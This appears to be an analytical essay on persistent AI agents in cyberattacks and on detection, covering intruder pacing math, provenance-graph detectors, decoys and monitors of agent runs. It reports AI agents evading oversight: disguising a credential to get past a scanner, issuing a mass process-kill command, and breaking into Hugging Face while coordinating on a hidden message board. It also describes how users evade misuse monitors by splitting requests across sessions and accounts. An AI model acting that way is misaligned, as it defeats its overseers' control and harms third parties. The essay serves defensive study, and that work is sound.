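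The activist behind GTG-50029 is the strongest case for skill. This one person developed, with Claude's help, a new way to take over certain websites, used it against at least four, and built a search engine for private information about political opponents. The attacker also tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would have brought the infection back. Anthropic says AI turns low-level activists into advanced persistent threats. The skill and the number of targets may fit that label, but the campaign lasted about a month, while those of APT1 and Volt Typhoon lasted years.

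Persistence failed in the GTG-50020 case. After finding one attack that worked, the operator repeated it with small changes against about 30 AI companies. The operator wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed. Anthropic is describing its own security, but the result is consistent with Littleton, where intruders also had time to keep trying and a barrier held.

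The cases are better evidence for speed and skill than for long-term patience. AI contributed to persistence mainly by making repetition easier and by keeping a record between sessions. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them, so the commitment to a goal came from them. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it sees only what people do with its own models, so the cases show what is possible but not how common it is.

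### Which lessons apply to agents

Removing an intruder once is often not enough, whether the intruder is a person or an agent. APT1 returned to its old victims, and the agents at OpenAI rebuilt their message board within a day of tests resuming. Neither group depended on any one member to return. A new recruit could take over an old operator's work from the unit's files, much as a new agent can continue from a shared record.

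Much of an agent's persistence may therefore come from its harness and its operator, just as APT1's came from its institution. A model that would lose track of its goal during a month of waiting could still take part in a long campaign if a timer started it once a week and it had good notes. GTG-20006 already had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access without human involvement. Volt Typhoon's routine of copying passwords every year or so would be easy to automate the same way.

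Human and AI campaigns are less similar in their economics. Human groups must pay salaries to keep people on one target for a year, so they have to choose targets that justify the expense. Anthropic expects cheaper labor from AI to make less valuable targets worth attacking. Past long campaigns were aimed mainly at governments and at companies with valuable secrets or services, so they may be a poor guide to whom patient AI agents would target.

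Arrests ended Lapsus$, while a government protected APT1. The threat of prison does not deter an agent, but an agent needs computing power, and an AI company can close an attacker's account immediately, a weakness APT1 never had. Some attackers have got around this with stolen access. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters ran attacks for about three weeks on an AI access key stolen from a victim, and the activist ran a whole campaign on stolen keys. Closing accounts also has no effect on a model that attackers have downloaded and run themselves.

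Restraint may be the hardest part of human patience for an agent to reproduce. The SolarWinds intruders ignored more than 99% of the networks they could have entered, and Volt Typhoon sometimes seems to have avoided using stolen passwords outside office hours. The agents in the 2026 incidents, by contrast, crashed a server and argued with strangers in public. An agent that keeps trying but can't judge when to stay quiet would probably get caught much sooner than the human groups did, unless its operator planned the pauses for it.

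Every group described here set out to attack its victims, but most of the agents in the 2026 incidents did not. The human campaigns are therefore a reasonable guide to what a spy agency or a criminal might do with persistent agents. They provide little evidence about how often an agent with a legitimate task would start an attack, or how long it would continue one that nobody had asked for.

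## How can defenders detect activity that is slow and faint?

Volt Typhoon stayed in some networks for years, partly by doing very little on most days. Many alarms can't catch an intruder like that because they check each hour or day separately. Suppose an alarm counts failed logins, which vary randomly around an average of 10 a day (a Poisson distribution), and an intruder adds one a day. To keep false alarms to about one every nine years, the defender has to set the limit at 23 failures in a day. With the intruder present, the count would reach 23 only about once every 960 days.

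With a limit of 18, the alarm would go off about every 31 days with the intruder present and about every 70 days without one. Someone would have to investigate each alarm, even though a single one would be weak evidence of an intrusion.

### When most alarms are false

Rare attacks make false alarms a bigger problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagines a small office whose computers log a million records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day leave ten records each, so 20 records in a million are hostile. If b is the hostile share of records, D the chance that the detector flags a hostile record and F the chance that it flags a harmless one, the share of alarms that are real is

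bD / [bD + (1 − b)F].

| Hostile records flagged | Harmless records flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Missing almost a third of the hostile records hardly changes the share of alarms that are real, but a higher false-alarm rate sharply reduces it. Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring the alarms long before that share fell to 2%.

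A patient intruder would make false alarms a bigger problem for this hypothetical office. If the only hostile activity were one record a day, a detector that caught every hostile record but also flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless ones would be right in about 9% of its alerts.

Acting on every alarm takes a lot of resources, and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* therefore proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to alarms. Waiting can help if the defender uses the time to collect more evidence and has a sound way to combine it.

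### Adding up weak evidence

Change-point detection adds up weak evidence over time to decide whether a process has changed. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe its best-known method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, which keeps a running score. Each day's count x changes the score by the logarithm of how much more likely that count is with the intruder than without. For averages of 11 and 10 events a day, the change is

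ℓ(x) = x ln(11/10) − 1,

or about 0.095x − 1. A day with 13 events adds 0.24 to the score, and a day with 8 events subtracts 0.24. The score never falls below zero, so the update rule is

W(today) = max[0, W(yesterday) + ℓ(x)].

The alarm goes off when the score W reaches a threshold h. The score tends to fall and stays near zero when there is no intruder, but rises by about 0.05 a day on average when there is one. Without the floor at zero, a quiet year would build up a large negative score, and an intruder could go unnoticed while the score climbed back to zero.

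If the defender knows both averages and each day's count is independent, no other method has a shorter worst-case average delay at the same rate of false alarms. To calculate that delay, let μ be the number of extra events a day divided by the standard deviation of the daily count. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, use two exact formulas for a version in which evidence arrives continuously:

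average time between false alarms = (2/μ²)(e^h − h − 1)

average delay = (2/μ²)(e^(−h) + h − 1).

These approximations are good for daily counts of this size. The standard deviation is √10, so 2/μ² is 20. If one false alarm is allowed in ten years, h is about 5.2 and the average delay is about 85 days, compared with 960 days for the daily limit.

An intruder could respond by slowing down. The table shows how many hostile actions it could complete before the alarm, assuming each action leaves one event and the defender tunes the score to the right rate.

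| Hostile actions a day | Average days until the alarm | Actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 56 |
| 1 | 85 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 235 | 118 |
| 0.2 | 730 | 146 |
| 0.05 | 2,100 | 105 |

Halving the pace from one action a day to one every two days lets the intruder complete about 1.4 times as many actions before being detected. A common shortcut overstates this gain. It estimates the detection delay by dividing the logarithm of the time between false alarms by the average daily rise in the score. This gives delays of about 170 days at the faster pace and 670 days at the slower one, so the slower intruder would complete twice as many actions. The shortcut is accurate only when the time between false alarms is far longer than the time needed to detect the intruder.

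The best pace for this intruder is about one action every five or six days, which allows about 147 actions. At a slower pace, even rare false alarms come often enough to limit the total. Slowing down therefore allows at most about 70% more actions than acting once a day. The intruder would gain more from stealth. If it still acted once a day but half its actions left no trace, detection would take 235 days, allowing 235 actions.

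Ramtin and colleagues show that the maximum number of actions grows with the square root of the time between false alarms. Accepting one false alarm a year instead of one in ten years would therefore cut that maximum from about 147 to about 46. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) extends the analysis to separate observations, such as daily counts. An intruder who knows the defender's false-alarm limit can still choose activity so faint that the delay in detecting it grows in proportion to the time between false alarms.

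Defenders can also shorten the delay by collecting better evidence. The next table returns to the intruder who acts once a day.

| Change to the defense | Average days until the alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| Add a second, independent signal that is equally informative | 49 |
| Halve the number of normal events | about 50 |
| Accept one false alarm a year | 43 |
| Make each hostile action leave two events | 28 |

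A second signal helps only if its random variation is independent of the first's. Tracking locked accounts as well as failed logins would add little, because failed logins cause lockouts. An organization that monitors many accounts also has less room for extra false alarms on each one. With 1,000 accounts, one false alarm per account every ten years already adds up to about two a week.

Real defenders don't know the intruder's pace, so they can't tune the score perfectly. If they tuned it for one extra event a day and the intruder added one every five days, the average delay would rise from 730 days to about 1,060. Running several scores with different settings would help, but it would cause more false alarms.

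### Slow network scans

Intruders often scan a network for a way in by trying to connect to many of its machines. Older detectors counted how many machines a source contacted within a fixed time, so a scanner could avoid them by slowing down. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) describes a detector that counts attempts instead of time. It needs only a record of whether each source's first connection to each machine succeeded. Scanners fail more often than ordinary visitors because they don't know which machines are in use.

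The researchers assumed that ordinary visitors succeed 80% of the time and scanners 20%. A scanner is then four times as likely to fail as an ordinary visitor, so each source starts with a score of 1, which is multiplied by four after each failure and divided by four after each success. The detector flags the source if the score reaches 99 and clears it if the score falls to 1/99. Four failures in a row bring the score to 256, which is enough to flag the source however far apart the failures are.

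Jung and colleagues tested the detector on a day of traffic from each of two research laboratories. It flagged more than 97% of the likely scanners that had contacted at least four machines, usually after four or five attempts. The laboratories' existing system flagged a source only after 20 attempts. More than 99% of the sources the new detector flagged were likely scanners. Most of the sources it flagged by mistake were web crawlers and proxies, which also try many addresses.

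These results may be too favorable. Nobody knew for certain which sources were scanners, so the researchers classified many of them by how often their connections failed, which is also what the detector measures. They acknowledge that this is nearly circular. A day of traffic also can't show how well the detector would work on a scan lasting months, during which an address may move from one computer to another.

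A scanner can also divide the work among many sources. If 100 hijacked routers each fail to connect to three machines, every router's score stops at 64 and the detector flags none of them, although together they have tried 300 machines. An earlier system called SPICE looked for links between sources over days or weeks, but it needed much more computing power.

The assumed success rates can also go out of date because machines and services on many networks come and go, as Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011) point out in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*. If ordinary connections succeeded only half the time, a harmless visitor's chance of failing four times in a row would rise from 0.16% to about 6%.

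### Connecting events weeks apart

A long intrusion leaves many kinds of evidence, and one count can't capture them all. A provenance graph records how processes, files and network connections on a computer affect one another. If a downloaded program writes a file in March and another program reads it in June, the graph connects the two events, no matter how many harmless events happened in between.

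Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues (2018) built HOLMES, a detector that makes such a graph from the operating system's activity logs. It looks for patterns based on MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, such as running a command after receiving data from an untrusted address. Each pattern belongs to a stage of an attack, such as getting in, exploring or stealing data. HOLMES connects the patterns only if information flowed between them, then combines their severity into a score, which is low for a single suspicious step and high for a connected series.

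The researchers tested HOLMES on attacks staged for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Across nine attack scenarios, the lowest attack score was 608 and the highest score for normal activity was 338, so any threshold between them separated the two. The researchers then fixed a threshold and ran HOLMES live for two weeks without knowing when attacks would come. They observed no missed attacks, but administrators logging in from unfamiliar addresses caused some false alarms.

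HOLMES doesn't need the steps of an attack to be close together in time, but these tests didn't measure how well it detects attacks spread over years, since the longest log in the nine scenarios covered just over eight days. HOLMES also keeps its graph in working memory, so monitoring more machines means keeping less history for each. Attackers may avoid detection by using separate entry points with no information passing between them. The method also relies on the logs being trustworthy and the system being uncompromised when monitoring starts.

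*UNICORN* (Han, Pasquier and colleagues, 2020) addresses the memory problem by continually condensing a machine's history into a fixed-size summary. The detector gradually gives less weight to old events, unless recent activity depends on them. It raises an alarm when the summary differs greatly from examples of normal operation, so it can detect attacks that nobody has described before.

On three sets of DARPA data, UNICORN caught every attack, and at least 98% of its alarms were real. It did worse on two attacks that Han and colleagues designed to resemble normal work on a software build server. It caught 96% of the first, with 85% of its alarms real, and 80% of the second, with 75% real. They think the DARPA attacks were easier to detect partly because the attackers spent time searching for weaknesses, which left traces. In their own tests, the attacker already knew the target and so took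 fewer visible steps, which patience alone would not have made possible.

Even these weaker results depend on attacks being common. Half the runs in each test were attacks. In the easier test, the percentages imply that UNICORN also flagged about one in six normal runs. At that rate, if only one run in a thousand were an attack, fewer than 1% of its alarms would correspond to attacks.

### What the public test data leave out

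Many newer detectors train neural networks on provenance graphs, and most researchers test them on the DARPA data. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) compared four of these detectors with a simple rule that flags any process whose program name or location did not appear in the training data. At alarm thresholds set in advance, the rule beat all four detectors on combined measures of missed attacks and false alarms, on all four DARPA datasets.

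The simple rule would be a poor defense against an intruder who, like Volt Typhoon, uses programs already on the machine. Since the rule still scored well on these data, a high score on them is weak evidence that a detector recognizes suspicious behavior. On the one dataset with much more detailed records than the rest, the researchers' own neural network clearly beat the other three. With a lower threshold it also beat the simple rule, although the researchers found that threshold by trying different ones on the test data.

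A detector can also raise a correct alarm without revealing much of the attack. On one dataset, 88% of the processes flagged by a detector called Velox were hostile, but it found almost none of the hostile processes. One correct alarm may be enough to start an investigation, but an investigator who removed only what Velox found would leave most of the intruder's work in place.

Tests on real company computers gave worse results. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried five detectors on two real attacks in *How Far Should We Need to Go*. They measured the chance that a detector would rate a random hostile item as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. The detectors averaged 61% on an attack that hijacked cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency, and 57% on a long-running theft of information.

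One detector, Nodlink, scored above 90% on both. It closely analyzes the commands that programs run, and the mining attack used unusual encoded ones. But it also flagged about 40,000 harmless processes in one server's logs from the first day of that attack. Xiao and colleagues found that these processes came from only 321 distinct programs, many of which ran repeatedly. In a separate test, grouping similar alerts cut the work of checking them by about two-thirds.

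The information thief had broken in before anyone installed a detector, so the training data included the attack. Nodlink still flagged the attack because hostile activity was rarer than normal activity. When trained on data from a clean test machine instead, Nodlink did little better than guessing because normal work on the real computer was so different. A detector can learn to treat the activity of an intruder who was there first as normal, but training it on clean data from another machine may be no better.

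### Decoys

A decoy is a fake account, file or machine that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Defenders need only record who touches it and investigate every contact. Decoys reduce the base-rate problem because they have almost no normal activity in which an attack could hide.

Decoys also work against patient intruders. Suppose one in 50 of the accounts an intruder might try is a decoy, and the intruder can't tell which. After 100 accounts, the intruder has an 87% chance of having tried at least one decoy, whether the attempts took an hour or two years. Under the discovery formula, an intruder with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 91% chance of eventually succeeding if 0.1% of failures lead to discovery, but a 34% chance if decoys raise the discovery rate to 2% of failures.

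These numbers are illustrative and hold only if the intruder cannot recognize a decoy. A skilled intruder might watch which accounts employees use and avoid the rest. An account with no history can look suspicious, so defenders have to make decoys look used and keep them up to date. Backup programs and the organization's own security scans may also touch every file or machine, including decoys, so defenders have to exclude them without creating an exception that an intruder could imitate. Decoys are therefore likely to work better against an agent that tries everything than against one that chooses carefully.

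### Lost logs, changing habits and many accounts

CUSUM needs to store only one number for each signal, and UNICORN only a summary, so both can raise an alarm after an organization has deleted the original logs. But investigators need those logs to find out how the intruder got in and what else they reached. If the average delay is 235 days and the organization keeps logs for 90 days, the record of the break-in will usually be gone, as it often was in the BRICKSTORM cases. Old logs also let defenders search for a technique that nobody knew about when the logs were recorded.

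Storage need not be the main obstacle. Milajerdi and colleagues' compact graph uses less than 5 bytes of memory per event on average. At that rate, a machine with ten million events a day would need about 18 gigabytes for a year. That is too much to hold in working memory for thousands of machines, but it is manageable on disk. Defenders who can't keep everything could keep logins, new programs and outgoing connections for longer than routine file activity. They should store copies on a separate system, because an intruder who controls a machine may be able to erase its logs. These measures don't help with devices that produce no useful logs.

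Changes in normal behavior are harder to deal with. If a new employee raises the normal average from 10 events a day to 11, CUSUM will raise an alarm after about 85 days, just as it would for an intruder. The defender could recalculate the average every month, but a steady intruder would then become part of the new average before the score rose enough to trigger an alarm. An average from only 30 days is also typically wrong by about 0.6 events a day, more than half the increase the defender is trying to detect.

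UNICORN's designers chose not to update their model after training, so that a slow intruder couldn't gradually change what counted as normal. As a result, UNICORN raises false alarms when legitimate work changes. Xiao and colleagues measured this problem on a computer whose activity changed every day. Three of the five detectors they tested wrongly flagged more than 23% of items, although there was no attack. A fourth, Orthrus, wrongly flagged less than 1%, but missed nearly everything in the two real attacks.

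Intruders can also spread their activity over many accounts. Suppose an intruder takes one hostile action a day, rotating among ten accounts that each have 10 normal events a day. A defender who combines all ten accounts must find one extra event among 100, and the average detection delay rises from 85 days to about 430. Provenance graphs can help by connecting the accounts through a shared file, program or server, but the intruder can reduce those connections by using separate tools and entry points.

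### Can tireless AI defenders restore the balance?

An AI defender could help most by making alarms easier to investigate. Suppose an organization monitors 1,000 accounts and accepts one false alarm per account each month. It would have to check about 33 alarms a day, too many for a small security team but probably not for a group of AI agents. The average delay in detecting an intruder who adds one event a day would fall from 85 days to about 12.

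The agents would still have to tell real alarms from false ones. If they passed on 1% of the false alarms, the security team would get only about one false alarm every three days. If they dismissed a fifth of real alarms at random, the delay would rise only to about 15 days, because the score would soon trigger another alarm. But if they mistook a particular intruder's activity for routine backups every time, checking more often wouldn't help. Intruders also choose some of the text that appears in logs, such as file names and commands, and could use it to mislead an AI model.

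In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a language model investigated an encoded command from the mining attack. It decoded the command, explained what each part did and identified a known mining script. This could save a person a lot of work, but one successful example doesn't show how often a model would miss an attack or suspect a harmless command.

Detection alone is also not enough. In the tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the AI defender that noticed its attacker fastest still failed to remove it. The attackers worked quickly and left plenty of evidence. Against a slow intruder, even a defender that never gets tired has to wait for the intruder to leave evidence. It could use that time to replace passwords, remove unused accounts, place new decoys and search old logs for weak signals. People easily postpone this tedious work, so AI persistence could help defenders a lot. The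 changes would also force an intruder to respond, and each response is another chance to detect it.

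## What does monitoring an AI agent's whole run add?

A company that runs an AI agent can record every action, its result and often the reasoning the agent writes before it acts. This is much more than the scattered traces an outside intruder leaves in a network's logs. Many safeguards use little of that record. They check each action as it comes up, block it if it is forbidden and ask the user to approve it if it is sensitive.

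*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) gives an example that this kind of check would miss. An agent lists some files, reads a settings file, summarizes the passwords in it and sends a "report" to an outside address. Each request can look like ordinary office work, but together they leak the passwords.

Checking actions separately is also a weak defense against an agent that keeps trying. Suppose a checker allows 5% of attempts at a forbidden action, and the agent makes each attempt in a different way. Over 20 attempts, the agent has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. If a monitor counted the refusals and stopped the run after the third, the chance would fall to 14% with the same checker.

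### How OpenAI's monitor works

The OpenAI model that disguised a login credential after a scanner blocked it needed only one more attempt to get past the scanner. After incidents like that, OpenAI paused the model's internal use and built a monitor that reviews the whole run as it happens. The monitor checks for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can inspect the actions and let the work continue if the alarm was false.

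Pausing is useful in a long run because the user probably isn't watching. But it leaves the decision to someone who wants the job finished, and a user who has seen many false alarms may dismiss the next alert without reading it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a newer safeguard that relies less on the user. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Its purpose is narrower than that of pausing, because it is meant to catch agents that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. Few legitimate runs should do either, so ending the task is easier to justify.

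OpenAI tested its monitor by replaying a small set of internal jobs in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the misses as low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to stop on a shared computing system. It did no damage only because it timed out, so the severity ratings may partly reflect luck.

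OpenAI published no catch rate or false-alarm rate for this test. The model didn't always repeat its earlier misbehavior in the replays, which makes before-and-after comparisons less certain. The jobs also all involved failures OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI saw no serious circumvention in the first several weeks after it restored access, but it had also retrained the model to remember instructions, so the monitor may be only part of the reason.

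### The alarm that would have come and the ones that did

OpenAI also has monitors that read agents' written reasoning. OpenAI found that the version in use by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. At the time of the incident, such monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not the cybersecurity tests where the attack began.

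This result may benefit from hindsight. For its review of the incident, OpenAI used investigators' findings to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behavior, and the retrospective test may have used the improved monitors. A fairer test would use the monitors as they stood in early July and count how often they paged someone about harmless runs. Newer models may also be harder to catch. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a study from AISI, found that many of the properties that allow agents to be monitored are weakening.

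The result also doesn't show that catching this attack required looking at whole runs. OpenAI has a separate tool that reviews single actions when they need special permissions. In preliminary testing, OpenAI found that this tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run checked. Breaking into another company's servers looks suspicious even out of context. In this incident, running the tests without such a monitor probably mattered more than whether the monitor judged single actions or whole runs.

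OpenAI's staff had also noticed the warning signs in late May and on June 27 without any of these tools, but they didn't stop the agents. When another alarm followed on July 5, the leaders handling the response didn't know about the message board that the June responders had found, or understand what the agents' communication meant. Staff treated each sign as a separate problem, much as a checker evaluates each action separately. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) asks why OpenAI still lacked sufficient monitoring after it learned that agents had reached the internet.

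A better monitor can't make up for staff failing to act on its flags. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of serious incidents and staff act on half of the flags, stopping about 48% of incidents. Flagging 99% of incidents would raise that to only about 50%, while acting on 90% of the flags would raise it to about 86%.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI staff must now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. Anthropic had similar weaknesses. It had generally reviewed only a sample of its test runs, after they had finished. In a separate process for checking training tasks, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings, and flawed tasks stayed in use for longer.

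### Catching harm in time

Tests on simulated misuse give the best published figures on how much monitors gain from seeing more of a run. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on 582 harmful jobs that a user had split into harmless-looking requests, typically about seven per job. They also ran the monitors on 583 harmless jobs and allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of them.

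They also measured whether the first flag came at a useful time. In one example, at message 25 an agent commits to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it mails the stolen passwords to the attacker. A first flag between those two messages counts as timely. The table gives the results with the small model Gemma 4 as the monitor.

| What the monitor did | Harmful jobs flagged | Harmful jobs with a timely first flag |
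|---|---|---|
| Judged the agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% |
| Read the whole conversation and judged the combined intent of the requests | 96% | 17% |
| Read the whole conversation and judged the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Picked out relevant quotations, then judged those | 93% | 50% |

Seeing the whole conversation let the monitor catch most of the jobs it missed when it saw one message at a time. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps. An early flag can still prevent harm, but it means stopping a run before the agent has done anything clearly wrong. When Pramod and colleagues also counted flags up to four messages early as timely, the timely share rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for the monitors they compared.

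Some of these figures are optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds using the test data. Fixing the thresholds in advance lowered the timely share by about 12 points on average. One AI model also wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools, so real runs may differ.

A monitor's accuracy can depend more on what it judges than on how much it sees. Pramod and colleagues also tested cases where the harmful instruction came from a source such as an email the agent had opened, not from the user. The monitor that judged the combined requests rated a harmful run as more suspicious than a harmless one only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. The monitor that judged the agent's actions did so 99% of the time, with the same view of the conversation.

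A 10% false-alarm rate is far too high for ordinary use. If one job in a thousand were harmful, only about 1% of the flags from even the best of these monitors would be correct. Providers could use such a monitor to choose which runs to send to a more careful monitor, but not to decide which accounts to shut down.

### Linking sessions and accounts

A user can avoid a monitor that reads whole conversations by making each request in a new conversation. The agent won't remember the earlier conversations, but the user can carry the results from one to the next. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested this with nine models and two harmful tasks. The attacker obtained most of what the task required 19% of the time when asking for everything in one message, 26% when spreading the requests over one conversation, and 37% when using separate conversations.

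Providers can respond by keeping a record for each user. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method. A model first condenses each interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, to a few hundred tokens. It then combines hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report on the overall pattern. The report rates the possible harm and cites particular interactions, so a human reviewer can check the originals.

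Monitoring an agent's whole run can reveal harm that no single interaction shows. Clicking a button on a website might be part of a software test, but thousands of clicks might be advertising fraud. The monitoring system can also catch harms that its instructions don't specifically cover, as it did when it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

Human raters judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to assess harm. Those figures don't show how many harmful users the whole system catches, because a summary can look complete and still omit a detail that matters only when combined with a later session. Even if each summary had an independent 98% chance of keeping the detail that mattered, the summaries of a ten-session attack would keep all ten details only 82% of the time.

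Isak and Dressman try to avoid that problem in their detector, Magnet, by deciding in advance what it should keep. Experts list the components that each kind of attack needs, such as a fake login page and an email to go with it. After every session, a model records which components the user has obtained. The detector flags the user once this record contains a set share of the components for any one attack.

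On 336 test cases, a detector that judged each session alone caught only 45% of the attacks, though 96% of its flags were correct. Choosing the 20 most suspicious messages across all sessions and judging them together raised the share caught to 72%. Magnet caught 75%, and its published scores imply that about 95% of its flags were correct. Most of the gain therefore came from judging messages from different sessions together. Isak and Dressman describe Magnet's running cost as moderate. Magnet can't recognize an attack that nobody has broken down in advance, and they tested only two kinds of harm.

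Giving a model every message from every session may work less well than giving it a selection. Azarafrooz found that when a model read the full log, it caught about half as large a share of attacks in a harder set of cases as in an easier one, even though the log fit comfortably in its context window. The share fell less for a monitor that kept only the 50 most informative fragments. Azarafrooz attributes the full-log model's drop to the large amount of irrelevant text. But the wording in the harder cases also sounded more innocent, so length may not explain the whole drop, and each set had only 54 cases.

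None of these methods catches everything. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that requests split into parts could often get past even a monitor its researchers had designed to link separate conversations.

### The privacy cost of a long memory

Magnet links sessions by user ID, so an attacker could avoid it by opening several accounts. Isak and Dressman suggest that providers could connect accounts through payment details, device characteristics or internet addresses, but they did not test this. Doing so would require collecting and comparing more personal data, and people who share an office network or a family credit card might look like one user.

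Keeping records for longer also makes innocent people look more suspicious. Someone who builds websites for a living may produce login pages and email templates for legitimate reasons. Suppose an attack has five components, and each month a harmless user has a 2% chance of obtaining each one they don't already have. If a detector flags anyone with three of the five and never deletes a record, it will flag about 7% of harmless users within a year and 53% within three years.

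Deleting records after 90 days would reduce the false alarms and the intrusion on privacy. But an attacker who obtained one component every two months would then never have more than two on record. To catch slower attackers, a provider has to keep everyone else's records for longer too.

Pramod and colleagues call such monitors a form of surveillance over users. They tested monitors on conversations in which the agent refused to take what would have been its first harmful action. With most of the models tested, even monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. A provider might therefore interrupt or investigate many users even though the agent had already refused.

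Summaries reduce how much private text a reviewer has to read, but they can still contain sensitive information. Anthropic applies the same access limits to the summaries as to the original conversations. Sumers and colleagues don't give a retention period or the cost of running the system.

### Long runs strain the monitor too

A monitor for a long run has to stay accurate as the run gets longer. *StepShield* (2026) tested how early an AI judge could catch an agent that was going wrong. The judge's score for early intervention fell from 0.71 on runs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate at finding an agent's first error on the longest quarter of runs. The incidents Anthropic disclosed involved runs of more than a thousand actions, far longer than the runs in *StepShield*.

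A monitor that is accurate on short runs may not be accurate on long ones. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and there was no sign of this drop in their short-session results. Developers therefore need to test each monitor on runs as long as the ones it will review.

A monitor can perform better when it sees only recent steps instead of the full history. The judge in *StepShield* scored highest, at 0.59, when given the current step and the five before it. It scored 0.55 with the full history and 0.52 with the current step alone. Using the full history also raised the delay per check from 510 to 850 milliseconds. But five steps of history would not reveal a plan that an agent had been following for a thousand actions, so a monitor for long runs also needs some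 way to look further back.

Reading the full history after every action would quickly become expensive. Suppose a run has 2,000 actions, each adding 1,000 tokens to the record.

| How the monitor reads the run | Tokens read in total |
|---|---|
| The whole history after every action | 2 billion |
| The current action and the five before it | 12 million |
| The whole history after every 100 actions | 21 million |

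The first method can use less computation by reusing stored results from earlier readings, but a developer could combine the other two methods and use less than a sixtieth as many tokens. The monitor would then catch obvious violations immediately and slower ones within a hundred actions, if it could recognize them in a long record.

When Wijk and colleagues investigated the Hugging Face incident, they had about 1,300 transcripts to review, often many millions of tokens each. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens. The investigators instead gave most of the reading to AI agents and used about $400,000 in API credits (paid access to a model) over six days. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although the total also covered other work, such as analyzing the message board. Reviewing 10,000 runs at the same rate would cost about $3 million.

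The AI agents' analysis was often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Several tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing, and one didn't make clear that an agent's change to Hugging Face's private code was malicious and deceptive.

The investigators checked what they could, but the AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to understand without context. All of it came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They still judged that they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

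## Which threat models change when agents persist?

Persistence weakens some defenses far more than others. A four-digit combination lock has 10,000 possible settings. At 30 seconds a try, a thief would need up to 83 hours to open it, so few thieves would bother. This kind of defense, called friction, makes an attack slow or tedious but not impossible. A hard barrier stops an attack no matter how long the attacker keeps trying. A modern encryption key, for example, can have about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a machine testing a trillion a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

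### Friction and hard barriers

The same distinction applies to software defenses. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report Anthropic's tests of how well the model finds software flaws and turns them into working attacks. They conclude that defenses relying mainly on friction "may become considerably weaker", because models running at large scale get through tedious steps quickly, but they expect hard barriers to remain important.

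The tedious steps of an attack used to take up scarce expert time. Mythos Preview wrote some attacks in hours that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. Two attacks based on known Linux flaws each took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

This speed came partly from skill. Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. More attempts can't explain a difference that large. But an attacker who needed only one working attack could have got it from either model by trying several hundred times. The test left out some of the browser's defenses, so both models would probably do worse against a complete browser.

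The evidence on hard barriers is mixed. Mythos Preview found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but several thousand scans produced no working remote attack, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to Linux's layers of defense. When the model started with an ordinary user account on the machine, it took full control, often by combining two to four flaws. It sometimes got past a defense that randomizes where the system keeps its code and data in memory. Carlini and colleagues count this defense as a hard barrier, but it fails if another flaw reveals the location.

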